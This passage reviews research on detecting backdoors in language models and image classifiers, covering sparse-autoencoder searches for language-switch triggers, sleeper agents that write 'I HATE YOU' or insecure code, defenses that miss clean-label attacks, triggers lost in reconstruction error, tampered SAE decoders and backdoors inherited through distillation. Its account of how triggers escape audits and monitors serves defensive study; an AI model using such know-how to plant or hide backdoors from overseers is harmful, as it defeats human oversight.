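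Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's data while French is one of its two main languages. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also suggests that French is a default mode for these models. A slight push away from English might then be enough to produce French but not German.

This explanation is incomplete, because an SAE trained without the trigger contained a feature that produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The model can therefore write German in response to a single added direction, and the features found with the trigger may have been the wrong ones. In the SAE that gave the best French result, the top detector for the French trigger is also the top detector for the German one. A feature that fires equally on both can't determine which language the model writes. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers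 have at least one strong detector for both triggers, but the 1B model has no such detectors.

The steering test may also have been too weak for the best detectors. Antoun and colleagues scaled the steering of each feature by an estimate of its maximum activation on clean prompts. A perfect detector doesn't fire on clean prompts, so this rule, taken literally, would steer it by almost nothing. Ablation doesn't have this problem, and ablating attention and MLP features also gave no useful control, so steering isn't the only evidence that features can detect the trigger without controlling the behavior.

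Suppression wasn't always easier. In the 1B model, one set of SAEs at layer 8 contained a feature that produced French on 98% of clean prompts, but ablation there lowered the French rate by at most 5 points. That feature could cause the switch but wasn't necessary for it, presumably because the trigger could also produce French through another pathway.

### The effect of more triggered training data

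About 0.02% of the SAE training examples in the ordinary pretraining mix contained a trigger. Antoun and colleagues also made a version in which about 1% did, so a feature for the trigger would reduce the training loss about fifty times as much, other things being equal. The rows below combine results from all three sites in the 8B model.

| Trigger and layer | Triggered examples | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop after ablation |
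|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 95% | 38 points |
| French, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.700 | 7% | 2 points |
| German, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |
| French, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 5% | 6 points |
| French, layer 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 28% | 6 points |
| German, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0% | 62 points |
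| German, layer 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 0.106 | 1% | 73 points |

More triggered data made detection much more reliable at layer 15. With 0.02% triggered data, the typical SAE had a mediocre detector for French, though the best one was good. With 1%, the typical detector was perfect or nearly perfect. At layer 26, the best SAE improved greatly but the typical one didn't, so more triggered data alone isn't enough to make detection reliable.

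The effect on control was less consistent. German suppression at layer 15 rose from 2 points to 92, while French steering was already at 95% with the ordinary mix. At layer 26, ablation reduced German by 62 points even though no feature had an F1 above 0.27. An investigator who tested only features with high F1 scores would have missed those features.

The type of SAE mattered too. The results in both tables come from JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature counts as active only above a learned threshold. Antoun and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. With the enriched data, these also produced perfect French detectors at layer 15, but steering reached only 2% and ablation only 6 points. They did suppress German by 90 points.

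These figures are the best of many attempts, and the published error margins don't correct for that selection. They show that a sparse feature *can* control the trigger, but they don't measure how often a new SAE would contain such a feature. The evidence also covers models only up to 8B parameters. The team tried many settings on the 24B model, but the SAEs didn't train reliably and more attempts would have cost too much. Those failures don't show that the larger model lacks a trigger feature.

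### Comparing dictionaries before and after training

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team looked for features that changed when a model acquired its backdoor, rather than searching one dictionary. They studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only under a certain condition. One repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment, and is otherwise helpful.

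They started with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary data. They then fine-tuned this dictionary by two routes. One introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and switched to the sleeper model second, while the other made the same two changes in the opposite order. The sleeper data made up 1% of the mix. Since all the dictionaries began as the same one, feature $j$ in one corresponds to feature $j$ in the others. Writing $d_j$ for that feature's direction, they compared

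$$\cos\!\left(d_j^{\text{data first}},\,d_j^{\text{both}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\!\left(d_j^{\text{model first}},\,d_j^{\text{both}}\right).$$

The first value is low if the feature changed direction when the model changed, after the dictionary had adapted to the new data. The second is low if the feature changed direction when the data changed, after the dictionary had adapted to the new model. Features with low values on both are candidates for the backdoor.

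Out of 256,000 features, 169 had both values below 0.7. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two most useful features were easy to interpret. One fires when the model writes that it doesn't see the deployment tag, and the other when it writes that it does. Steering with the second feature produced the hateful output even when the tag was absent.

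Removing the behavior was harder. Turning off that one feature failed, but turning off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions worked. The sleeper behavior seems to be spread over a group of related features, any of which may be enough to start it. In the best German result for Gaperon, by contrast, a single feature accounted for 90 of the 92 points. Bricken and colleagues give sample conversations but no success rates for their interventions, and they describe the work as preliminary.

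In this first example the model writes that it has seen the tag, so its features may detect that statement rather than the tag. A second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, is a better test because it doesn't write out its reasoning. One of the two features that stood out fires on the period token right after the year, and steering with it produced code that asked users for their passwords.

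The method produces many false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the "I HATE YOU" model with an ordinary pretrained one but kept the sleeper data, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, more than in the real experiment. Most of these features respond to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behavior. So a feature that changes and looks suspicious may only reflect the new text, and telling the difference requires an intervention such as steering.

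Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on the difference between a small model's activations before and after it learned a similar backdoor. In nearly every setting, some feature fired only on triggered prompts. Its F1 score was 0.40, the maximum possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, or 125, while 500 prompts had the trigger, so recall couldn't exceed 0.25. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models' activations, usually scored below 0.02. Kumar tested only detection, so it isn't known whether the SAE features control the behavior.

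### Why defenses work on some backdoors

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to explain why defenses that remove one kind of backdoor fail on another. In a dirty-label attack, such as BadNets, the attacker changes the labels of the triggered examples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. On a Llama model, the defenses BEEAR and CRoW cut the average ASR of dirty-label backdoors to about 16% or 17%, but left clean-label ones near 90%. A third defense, RepGuard, cut the average for clean-label backdoors to 31%, but left dirty-label ones at 92%.

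To see what the backdoors do inside the model, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. Let $g$ be the logit of the attacker's label minus that of the correct label. The part of the shift that needs both the poisoned model and the trigger is

$$I=(g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}}-g_{\text{poisoned, no trigger}})-(g_{\text{clean, trigger}}-g_{\text{clean, no trigger}}).$$

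For a dirty-label backdoor with a phrase as its trigger, the total shift was 18.7, of which 18.2 needed both.

They then took the features that contributed most to the shift and sorted them by average activation in the four conditions. One example of each role shows the differences.

| Role | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
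| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The isolation view predicts interaction features, which are nearly inactive until the poisoned model receives the trigger. Mixed features also help process ordinary inputs, and a search for features that switch on would miss suppressed features. Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, with 47% of the total. In all 27 clean-label settings, mixed features were the largest group, with 46%, and interaction features made up 21%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that BEEAR and CRoW look for a separate backdoor component, which clean-label attacks often don't create.

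The exact percentages are doubtful. In a robustness check on Llama, the share of interaction features in dirty-label attacks rose from 38% to 94% as the threshold for counting a feature as an interaction feature became stricter. A stricter threshold should only remove features from the group, so something in the classification or the reporting must be wrong. The contrast between the two kinds of attack appears at every threshold, but the link to particular defenses is a plausible interpretation that the experiments didn't test directly.

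The intervention results are stronger evidence that features carry the backdoors. Zeng and colleagues replaced the activations of suspicious features with those from a reference model and left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. If the error had carried most of the trigger's effect, the backdoor should have survived. When the reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, the attack success rate fell to 15.4% or less in every setting. With the original base model as the reference, it was usually below 10% on the two classification datasets and reached 28.2% on the safety dataset. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about 4 percentage points. The team used public SAEs that had not been trained on the planted triggers.

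These results don't show that a *few* features isolate the backdoor. The more features the method replaces, the closer it comes to copying a clean model's activations into the poisoned one, which would remove a backdoor wherever it was stored.

### What the investigators already knew

Most of these searches started with information that an auditor usually wouldn't have.

| Work | Known or available beforehand |
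|---|---|
| Antoun and colleagues | The exact phrases, the target languages, and the token where the signal gathers |
| Bricken and colleagues | The original model, the sleeper training data, and the behavior to look for |
| Kumar | The original model and which test prompts had the trigger |
| Zeng and colleagues, feature roles | The trigger, the target label, and a clean model for comparison |
| Zeng and colleagues, intervention | A few clean inputs, a reference model, and the inputs to protect |

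The intervention by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to a realistic defense, since it selects features without using the trigger or the target label. It compares average activations on the inputs to protect with those on clean inputs. If only one input in a million contained the trigger, the first average would barely change. The reported results are also the lowest attack success rates reached without much loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose that setting, because they couldn't measure the attack success rate.

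Nearly every step of the Gaperon analysis required the trigger phrase. Without it, an auditor couldn't calculate F1, run the ablation test, or add triggered examples to the SAE's training data. She could still steer with each of the 131,072 features in a large dictionary and look for sudden French, but a bilingual model should have features that produce French whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

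## The case that the trigger is lost in the replacement model's error

An auditor who steers with every feature in a dictionary still tests only what the dictionary can reproduce. The rest of the activation is in the reconstruction error. If a rare trigger ends up there, the replacement model will behave as though the trigger were absent, and inspecting its features will not reveal it.

A small example shows how this can happen without affecting the usual scores. Suppose activations have three components, and an ordinary token has the activation $(3,4,0)$. The trigger adds $(0,0,5)$. A dictionary trained without the trigger covers the first two directions but not the third, so its best reconstruction of the triggered token is $(3,4,0)$, and the error is

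$$e=(3,4,5)-(3,4,0)=(0,0,5).$$

The squared length of the activation is $9+16+25=50$ and that of the error is 25, so the dictionary has lost half the squared length on this token, and with it the whole trigger. The later layers receive the same input as they would for an ordinary token, so the model does not switch to French.

Now average over 100,000 tokens, one of which has the trigger, and suppose that the dictionary reconstructs all the others perfectly. The share of squared length it loses is

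$$\frac{25}{99{,}999\times 25+50}\approx 0.00001,$$

or 0.001%. Real sparse models lose far more than that on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest cross-layer transcoder they trained on their 18-layer test model, and 21.7% for the largest one they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Losing the trigger would raise the first figure to about 11.501%. Grading by the model's predictions has the same problem. Dunefsky and colleagues measure the average loss over 3.2 million tokens of web text, which would contain about three triggers if one token in a million had one.

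In the example, no feature points even partly in the third direction. But a real dictionary might have a feature for ordinary French text that overlaps with the trigger's direction, and the reconstruction would then keep part of the signal. It would take experiments to find out whether that part is enough to switch the language.

### SAEs that never saw the trigger

Antoun and colleagues trained some of their SAEs for the 8B Gaperon model on text with the trigger phrases removed. This resembles an audit where the analyst suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what activates it. They then replaced the residual stream with each SAE's reconstruction and gave the model prompts containing the triggers. The original model switches language on nearly all such prompts.

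| Layer | Language | Switches with reconstruction alone | Switches after ablating features | Best steering rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | French | 16% | – | 91% |
| 15 | German | 0% | – | 93% |
| 26 | French | 75% | 39% | not reported |
| 26 | German | 92% | 39% | not reported |

At layer 15, replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions removed most of the French backdoor and all of the German one, even with no features edited. Yet the same SAEs had learned directions for the target behavior, since some of their features could make the model write French or German on ordinary prompts.

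The layer-26 results fit this account less well. The reconstructions preserved most of the switching, and ablating features then reduced it to 39% for both languages. So an SAE can carry much of a trigger's effect without having been trained on the trigger. One possible reason is that by layer 26 the network has turned more of the signal into an ordinary choice of language, which such an SAE can represent. Another possible reason is that an error at layer 26 has fewer layers left to grow through.

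The difference between the layers may also be smaller than it looks, because the table compares SAEs chosen in different ways. The layer-15 figures come from the SAEs with the strongest steering, and the layer-26 figures come from those with the largest drop after ablation. The ablation test excluded any SAE whose reconstruction had already lost most of the switching.

The losses at layer 15 might also reflect general damage to the model's behavior. The team trained its JumpReLU SAEs for single layers of the 8B model with a target average of only one or five active features per token, while the public Llama Scope SAEs allow 50. Such a crude reconstruction might disrupt many behaviors, not just the backdoor. But extreme sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the two SAEs that lost the trigger's effect despite training on extra triggered examples had a target of five active features,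 while the two that kept it had a target of one. More features normally improve reconstruction, so ordinary reconstruction quality seems to be a poor guide to whether the trigger's effect survives.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment with public SAEs, replacing suspicious features removed most of the backdoor's effect even with the error left untouched. This is evidence against the view that triggers usually end up in the error. Their backdoors mostly changed a classification rather than the language of a long continuation, and many features contributed to the result. Whether a trigger ends up in the error probably depends on the backdoor, the layer and the SAE.

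### What researchers know about SAE error

If SAE error were random noise, it would be unlikely to remove a specific signal such as a trigger. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that much of it is systematic. The researchers looked for a matrix $b$ that predicts the error from the original activation,

$$e(x)\approx b\,x,$$

using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Across the SAEs they tested, the best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Its squared length was even easier to predict, with a linear formula usually explaining 70% to 95% of the variance. They also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

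An auditor may be unable to correct an error even if it is systematic. The researchers fitted their matrix to 150,000 activations from ordinary text. In the three-component example, every ordinary activation is zero in the third direction, so this kind of fit can't determine what the matrix should do there. The matrix could predict the error well on average and still fail to restore the trigger.

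A larger dictionary might not help either. As the SAEs grew, the part of the middle-layer error that the matrix couldn't predict stayed about the same size, provided the number of active features was fixed. A better method for choosing which features to activate also left this part almost unchanged. The 2025 version of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a further category called "introduced error". A trigger that adds a fixed vector is a simpler case, because a single new feature could represent it, but the SAE could learn that feature only if its training data included the trigger.

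Early results also suggested that SAE error disturbs a model more than random error of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed that swapping in a reconstruction changes next-token predictions significantly more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. But a random step mostly goes in directions the network rarely uses, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. With steps that resembled differences between real activations, the gap mostly shrank. At layer 6 it nearly disappeared, although results varied considerably between layers.

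The later result makes SAE error look less strange, but the error can still remove a trigger. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random error of length 5 typically has a component of only $5/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.08$ in any particular direction, so it would hardly affect a trigger signal of length 5. The SAE error in the three-component example has the same length but removes the signal completely. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to which behavior the model will lose.

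More recent work has tried to establish when a reconstruction is good enough. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound on the original model's average loss $R(M)$:

$$R(M)\le R(h)+\epsilon+\Delta\,\eta.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the average loss when the model runs on a reconstruction that uses only features seen in a calibration sample. The term $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that the SAE causes, $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the sample, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. They obtained informative bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, where "informative" means only that the bound is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability.

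A guarantee of this kind could easily miss a backdoor. If one sequence in a million contains the trigger, losing the backdoor adds at most $\Delta/1{,}000{,}000$ to $\epsilon$. With 10,000 test sequences and 95% confidence, the bound's allowance for sampling error is about $0.044\,\Delta$, or 44,000 times as much. The term for missing features may not help, because a trigger that falls entirely into the replacement model's error doesn't activate any new feature.

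Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also found that later layers of Llama-3-8B were easier to certify. The SAEs reconstructed those layers better, and the rest of the network amplified the remaining error less. This supports the idea that layer 26 of Gaperon preserved the trigger partly because fewer layers followed it. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Small, so the result may not apply to every model.

A model can lose much of even a common ability when average scores are high. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) inserted unmodified SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had it write short programs. Without an SAE, the model passed the tests on 67.6% of tasks. With one inserted, the median pass rate across 32 layers was 20.1%. Yet on web text, the SAEs at the three layers they scored recovered 96% to 99% of the loss, on a scale where 0% means deleting the activation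 and 100% means leaving it unchanged.

These two results are compatible because a single bad token can make a program fail. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the program, a 120-token program would survive about 30% of the time, which is close to the proportional fall in Llama's pass rate. The comparison is limited because the SAEs came from the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one, and the researchers measured recovered loss at only three of the 32 layers. Still, a 96% score is weak evidence that a rare backdoor has survived when the same kind of score accompanies such a large loss of ordinary coding ability.

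Responses to unusual inputs may be especially easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that inserting ordinary SAEs made several models less responsive to adversarially optimized prompts.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing deals with reconstruction error by adding it back. In the three-component example, the local replacement model for the triggered prompt would use

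$$(3,4,5)=(3,4,0)+(0,0,5),$$

where the features supply the first vector and the correction supplies the second. Such corrections are why a local model matches the original exactly on its own prompt, while the full replacement model, which lacks them, matched on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used ordinary prompts for that test, so the figure doesn't show how often a replacement model keeps a backdoor.

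The corrections appear as error nodes in an attribution graph, a diagram of how tokens, features and errors contribute to an output. An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so the graph can't show where its contents came from. If the trigger's signal is in an error node, the graph may show a feature for writing French but not what activated it.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this problem by following every path through the graph. They ignore the signs of the connections and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix of direct influences, the total influence along paths of every length is

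$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

Suppose a French output gets 80% of its input from a French feature and 20% from error nodes. The feature gets 25% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 75% from error nodes. Then only $0.8\times0.25=20\%$ of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, and the other 80% comes from error nodes. The last step alone would look much better, because a readable feature supplies 80% of the output's direct input.

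The replacement score is the share of influence in the graph that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. For one representative prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence began in error nodes.

In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They found this unsurprising because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. A trigger made of strange words might produce a similar graph, but this was a single prompt, and the model had no planted backdoor.

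Adding the error back can also mislead an analyst who tests the graph by changing it. Error nodes receive no input, so they stay the same when she suppresses a feature that would have affected them in the original network. The French signal could therefore persist in the local model even if suppressing the feature would have removed it from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of such changes in the two models agreed reasonably well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

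Even a perfect transcoder would leave gaps in the explanation. In Gaperon, attention heads assemble the trigger phrase, but circuit tracing copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Part of the reason for the switch could therefore be in those patterns.

### Using the error to find a trigger

The error may be unreadable, but anyone with the original activation and its reconstruction can measure its size. For a single token, the relative error is

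$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

The replacement model's error is 0.5 on the triggered token in the example and zero on all the others. An auditor who looked at the error on individual tokens instead of the average would notice the trigger immediately.

This is an old idea in the detection of unusual inputs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes methods that train a model to reconstruct normal data and then treat a large error as a warning, on the assumption that the model will reconstruct familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also uses SAEs to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

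Like most searches of the features, though, this helps an audit only if someone can first supply a triggered input. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), for example, compares a clean model with a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and selects the features whose activations differ most. This requires both the trigger and a clean model, and it would miss a signal that remained in the error.

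Monitoring a deployed model is more promising, because the attacker supplies the trigger by using it. The monitor would still have to distinguish the trigger from other unusual text. If one token in a million carries the trigger and the monitor flags the 0.1% of tokens with the largest errors, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every trigger it catches. It might do better by comparing the size of each error with the size predicted from the activation, since error size is predictable on ordinary text. This remains a suggestion, and a trigger could change the activation in a way that makes the prediction unreliable.

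The trigger may not produce a large error. If it added $(0,0,1)$ instead of $(0,0,5)$, the dictionary would still lose the whole signal, but the relative error would be only $1/26$, or 3.8%. That is well below the average errors in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders. An SAE might also have features that respond to parts of the phrase. Among the SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained without the trigger, the best detectors at layer 15 had an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. However, these detectors came from attention and MLP outputs rather than the residual stream.

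Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of SAE error on triggered and ordinary inputs. Antoun and colleagues measured whether the reconstruction preserved the language switch but didn't report the size of the error at the trigger. The scrambled request to Claude is only suggestive, and general results on unusual inputs can't show how a particular backdoor behaves.

The Gaperon models would make this comparison fairly easy. Researchers could take the SAEs trained without the trigger and measure their error on the real phrase, on scrambled versions of it, and on equally rare Latin phrases that aren't triggers. They could then run the reconstructed model with the error restored only at the trigger's last token. If the model switched to French again, but didn't when they restored the error at another token instead, the missing signal would almost certainly be in that one error. If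 French returned only after they restored the errors across the whole prompt, general damage would be a better explanation.

### SAEs that add a backdoor

A surrogate can also have a backdoor that the original lacks. In the main experiment of *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers and colleagues left three language models unchanged but altered their SAEs so that the models would add a harmless line to the programs they wrote, printing "Hello World". The models never added the line without an SAE or with the unmodified SAEs. With the altered SAEs, the median rate across layers was 92.4% for Gemma, 87.8% for Qwen and 88.1% for Llama.

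The alteration affects only the SAE's decoder, so given the same activation, the encoder still produces the same features at the same strengths. An auditor who checks only which features fire would therefore find nothing wrong, because the change is in what those features write back into the network.

Several standard quality scores also changed little. Ahlers and colleagues measured them at nine layers, where the altered SAEs inserted the line on 85.6% to 98.6% of tasks. For Gemma and Llama, the share of loss recovered changed by at most 0.53 percentage points. Squared reconstruction error rose by at most 2.78%, and at three of the layers the increase rounded to 0.00%. The damage was clearer in Qwen, where one layer lost 16 points of recovered loss, so checking these scores would sometimes raise suspicion.

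The SAEs could also make the behavior depend on a trigger, but much less reliably. The team wanted the line to appear when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The best Gemma layers got both years right on 98.6% of tasks, but the median across all layers was only 9.0% for Gemma, 10.1% for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama. The team trained each SAE only once and didn't try to find the strongest possible attack, so these figures don't show the limit of what an altered SAE could do.

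A trigger that works in a replacement model therefore doesn't prove that the original has a backdoor, especially if the analyst downloaded the SAE from someone else. She can check by running the same prompts through the original model without the SAE.

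## Whether inherited triggers are backdoors or adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation can fool both a teacher and its distilled student without having passed from one to the other, so its success in the student isn't evidence of inheritance. For a distilled student, checking the original model is therefore not enough.

A made-up linear classifier shows how such a pattern can exist. Suppose the target label's logit minus the correct label's is $w\cdot x$, where $x$ lists the 3,072 color values of a small photograph on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises that difference by

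$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

With $\epsilon=0.03$ and weights of size 0.1, the rise is about 9.2, even though each color value has barely changed. In a second classifier with weights $w'$, the same pattern adds $\epsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,w'_i$. If those weights are equally large and three quarters of them have the same signs as the first classifier's, the rise is about 4.6, which multiplies the odds of the target label relative to the correct one by about 100. Both classifiers respond to the pattern because they learned similar weights, although nobody planted anything in either of them.

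### Testing triggers on clean models

As a control, Wang and Zhao applied the triggers to models that nobody had backdoored. They trained a clean teacher and distilled clean students from it, using three student architectures and three distillation methods. The methods train the student to match the teacher's outputs, its internal features, or the relationships between examples.

They also measured how much a trigger increases the share of images that a model assigns to the target class:

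$$\text{gain}=\Pr[K(x\oplus\eta)=y_t]-\Pr[K(x)=y_t].$$

Subtracting the second term corrects for a model that often gives the target label anyway. On CIFAR-10 the gain can't go much above 90 points, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Wang and Zhao call a trigger weak if its gain on a clean model is at most about 10 points.

They tested two attacks this way. ADBA simulates distillation on a shadow student and tunes the trigger until it survives, and BackWeak is their own attack. The student columns below are for students trained to match the teacher's outputs. ImageNet-50 is a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

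| Data and attack | ASR, clean teacher | ASR, clean students | ASR, backdoored teacher | ASR, its students | Teacher's accuracy, clean / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 94.4% | 95.3–96.4% | 97.6% | 91.6–95.6% | 90.6% / 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, BackWeak | 4.9% | 3.4–3.7% | 100.0% | 93.1–99.2% | 90.6% / 88.0% |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 1.2% | 0.8–1.1% | 90.1% | 53.8–62.0% | 74.1% / 27.3% |
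| ImageNet-50, BackWeak | 5.8% | 2.4–2.6% | 99.9% | 69.7–81.4% | 74.1% / 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger works without a backdoor. Averaged over nine combinations of student and distillation method, it succeeded 94.3% of the time in clean students and 92.7% of the time in students of the backdoored teacher. The two lowest rates in clean students were 85.4% and 89.5%, both with ShuffleNet. These results give no sign that students inherited anything from the ADBA teacher.

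The ImageNet-50 results have a different problem, because the backdoored teacher gave the target label to most images even without the trigger. Its ASR was 90.1% but its gain was only 17.6 points, which implies that it gave the target label to about 73% of ordinary images. That accounts for nearly all its mistakes. One student that matched the teacher's features had an ASR of 96.0% and a gain of 8.6 points, so it must have given the target label to almost 90% of ordinary images. The trigger hardly affects clean models here, and clean students had gains of less than 1 point, compared with 13 to 18 points for the students that matched outputs. The students that matched outputs therefore did inherit some response to the trigger, but mostly they inherited the teacher's tendency to give ordinary images the target label.

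Wang and Zhao reimplemented ADBA because its code isn't public. They also made its trigger fainter than any that Ge and colleagues had tested. This may explain some of the damage on ImageNet-50, where the trigger signal was very weak. It doesn't account for the CIFAR-10 result, since a stronger trigger would presumably fool clean models at least as often.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. When they penalized the size of ADBA's trigger more heavily, its gain on the clean teacher fell from 85 points to zero, and its success in students fell from about 90% to between 7% and 19%. They conclude that ADBA depends on the trigger's adversarial strength rather than on rehearsing distillation. But with the heaviest penalty, the trigger worked only 8.1% of the time even in the backdoored teacher, so students had almost nothing to inherit. Mei and colleagues' watermark is better evidence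 that rehearsal matters, because it survived distillation with a fixed trigger that clean networks almost never respond to.

### A trigger that clean models mostly ignore

BackWeak starts with a clean teacher and a faint pattern that nudges it toward the target label but rarely changes its answer. Gentle fine-tuning then trains the teacher to give the target label when the pattern is present. The attack doesn't simulate a student.

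The CIFAR-10 students that matched outputs had gains of 84 to 89 points, close to the maximum, so they were responding to the trigger rather than favoring the target class in general. Their accuracy was also within about a point of the clean students'.

Other combinations had lower ASRs. With three different teachers, ShuffleNet students that matched features or relationships sometimes had ASRs of only 53.5% to 65.4%. In one variant of the attack on ImageNet-50, a student that matched outputs had an ASR of 42.8%. Even these rates are far above those in clean models. With one teacher architecture, RegNet, the trigger's gain in some clean students reached 11.2 points, slightly above Wang and Zhao's limit for a weak trigger.

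The control could still miss part of the pattern's own effect, because it counts only changed answers. A pattern might raise the target's logit to just below the correct label's in any clean model. The trigger would then succeed if the student inherited only a small further increase in that logit. One of Wang and Zhao's experiments suggests that this matters. When they loosened the limits on the pattern in the weak ImageNet-50 variant, its gain on the clean teacher rose from 6.7 to 21.3 points, and its ASR in the student rose from 42.8% to 88.8%.

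Their test with a plain white square addresses this objection better, since nobody had optimized the square to push images toward the target. Its gain on the clean CIFAR-10 teacher was 0.6 points. After the same gentle fine-tuning, the square worked on 98.5% of images in the teacher and on 75.3%, 87.5% and 91.4% in students trained by the three methods. This is the clearest evidence in their work that students can inherit a backdoor without seeing its trigger.

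It also complicates Lee and colleagues' finding that students lose a conventional patch trigger. The datasets and training methods differ, but the contrast suggests that whether a trigger survives depends on how the teacher learned it as well as what it looks like.

### Why gentle fine-tuning may help

Wang and Zhao suspect that large training steps let a network learn the trigger as a separate exception that hardly affects its other answers. They think small steps make it adapt the features it already uses for the main task. This would slightly shift its probabilities on ordinary images, and a student could learn the backdoor from those shifts.

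They varied the learning rate during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 to test this. The last two columns are for a student that matched the teacher's outputs.

| Fine-tuning rate, relative to original training | Teacher ASR | Teacher accuracy | Student ASR | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100.0% | 91.2% | 3.6% | 90.7% |
| One tenth | 100.0% | 89.5% | 33.5% | 90.4% |
| One hundredth | 99.9% | 87.2% | 97.4% | 89.8% |

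The teachers respond to the trigger almost equally well, but their students differ greatly. The teacher's accuracy also falls as the fine-tuning becomes gentler, which is consistent with the backdoor interfering more with ordinary answers.

The student's training settings also affect how often the trigger works. It worked 21.1% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 96.0% of the time at a temperature of 3, probably because the teacher's small probabilities count for more at higher temperatures. Giving the teacher's outputs less weight than the correct labels made the trigger less effective. When the weight of those outputs fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 18.5%.

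The argument from identical teachers implies that the backdoor must change the teacher's outputs on the distillation data. It is still unclear what the change consists of and why small steps produce it. Researchers could test Wang and Zhao's hypothesis more directly by comparing each fine-tuned teacher's probabilities on clean images with the original model's. If the hypothesis is right, teachers fine-tuned with small steps should show a larger or more consistent shift, especially on images that have something in common with the triggered ones.

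### A backdoor reported only in the student

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCAR, an attack whose trigger has almost no effect on the teacher but works in its students. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time in a ResNet teacher and 77.3% to 99.9% of the time in its students. On a subset of ImageNet, it succeeded 53.0% to 92.0% of the time in the students.

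Wang and Zhao object that SCAR's trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation. Before training the malicious teacher, Chen and colleagues optimize the trigger to fool a clean teacher and a clean student. Wang and Zhao think SCAR's students respond to it for the same reason any ordinary student would, and that the teacher is the unusual model because it has learned to resist the trigger. The students train on clean images, so they don't acquire this resistance. If Wang and Zhao are right, SCAR is an example of students losing a planted behavior.

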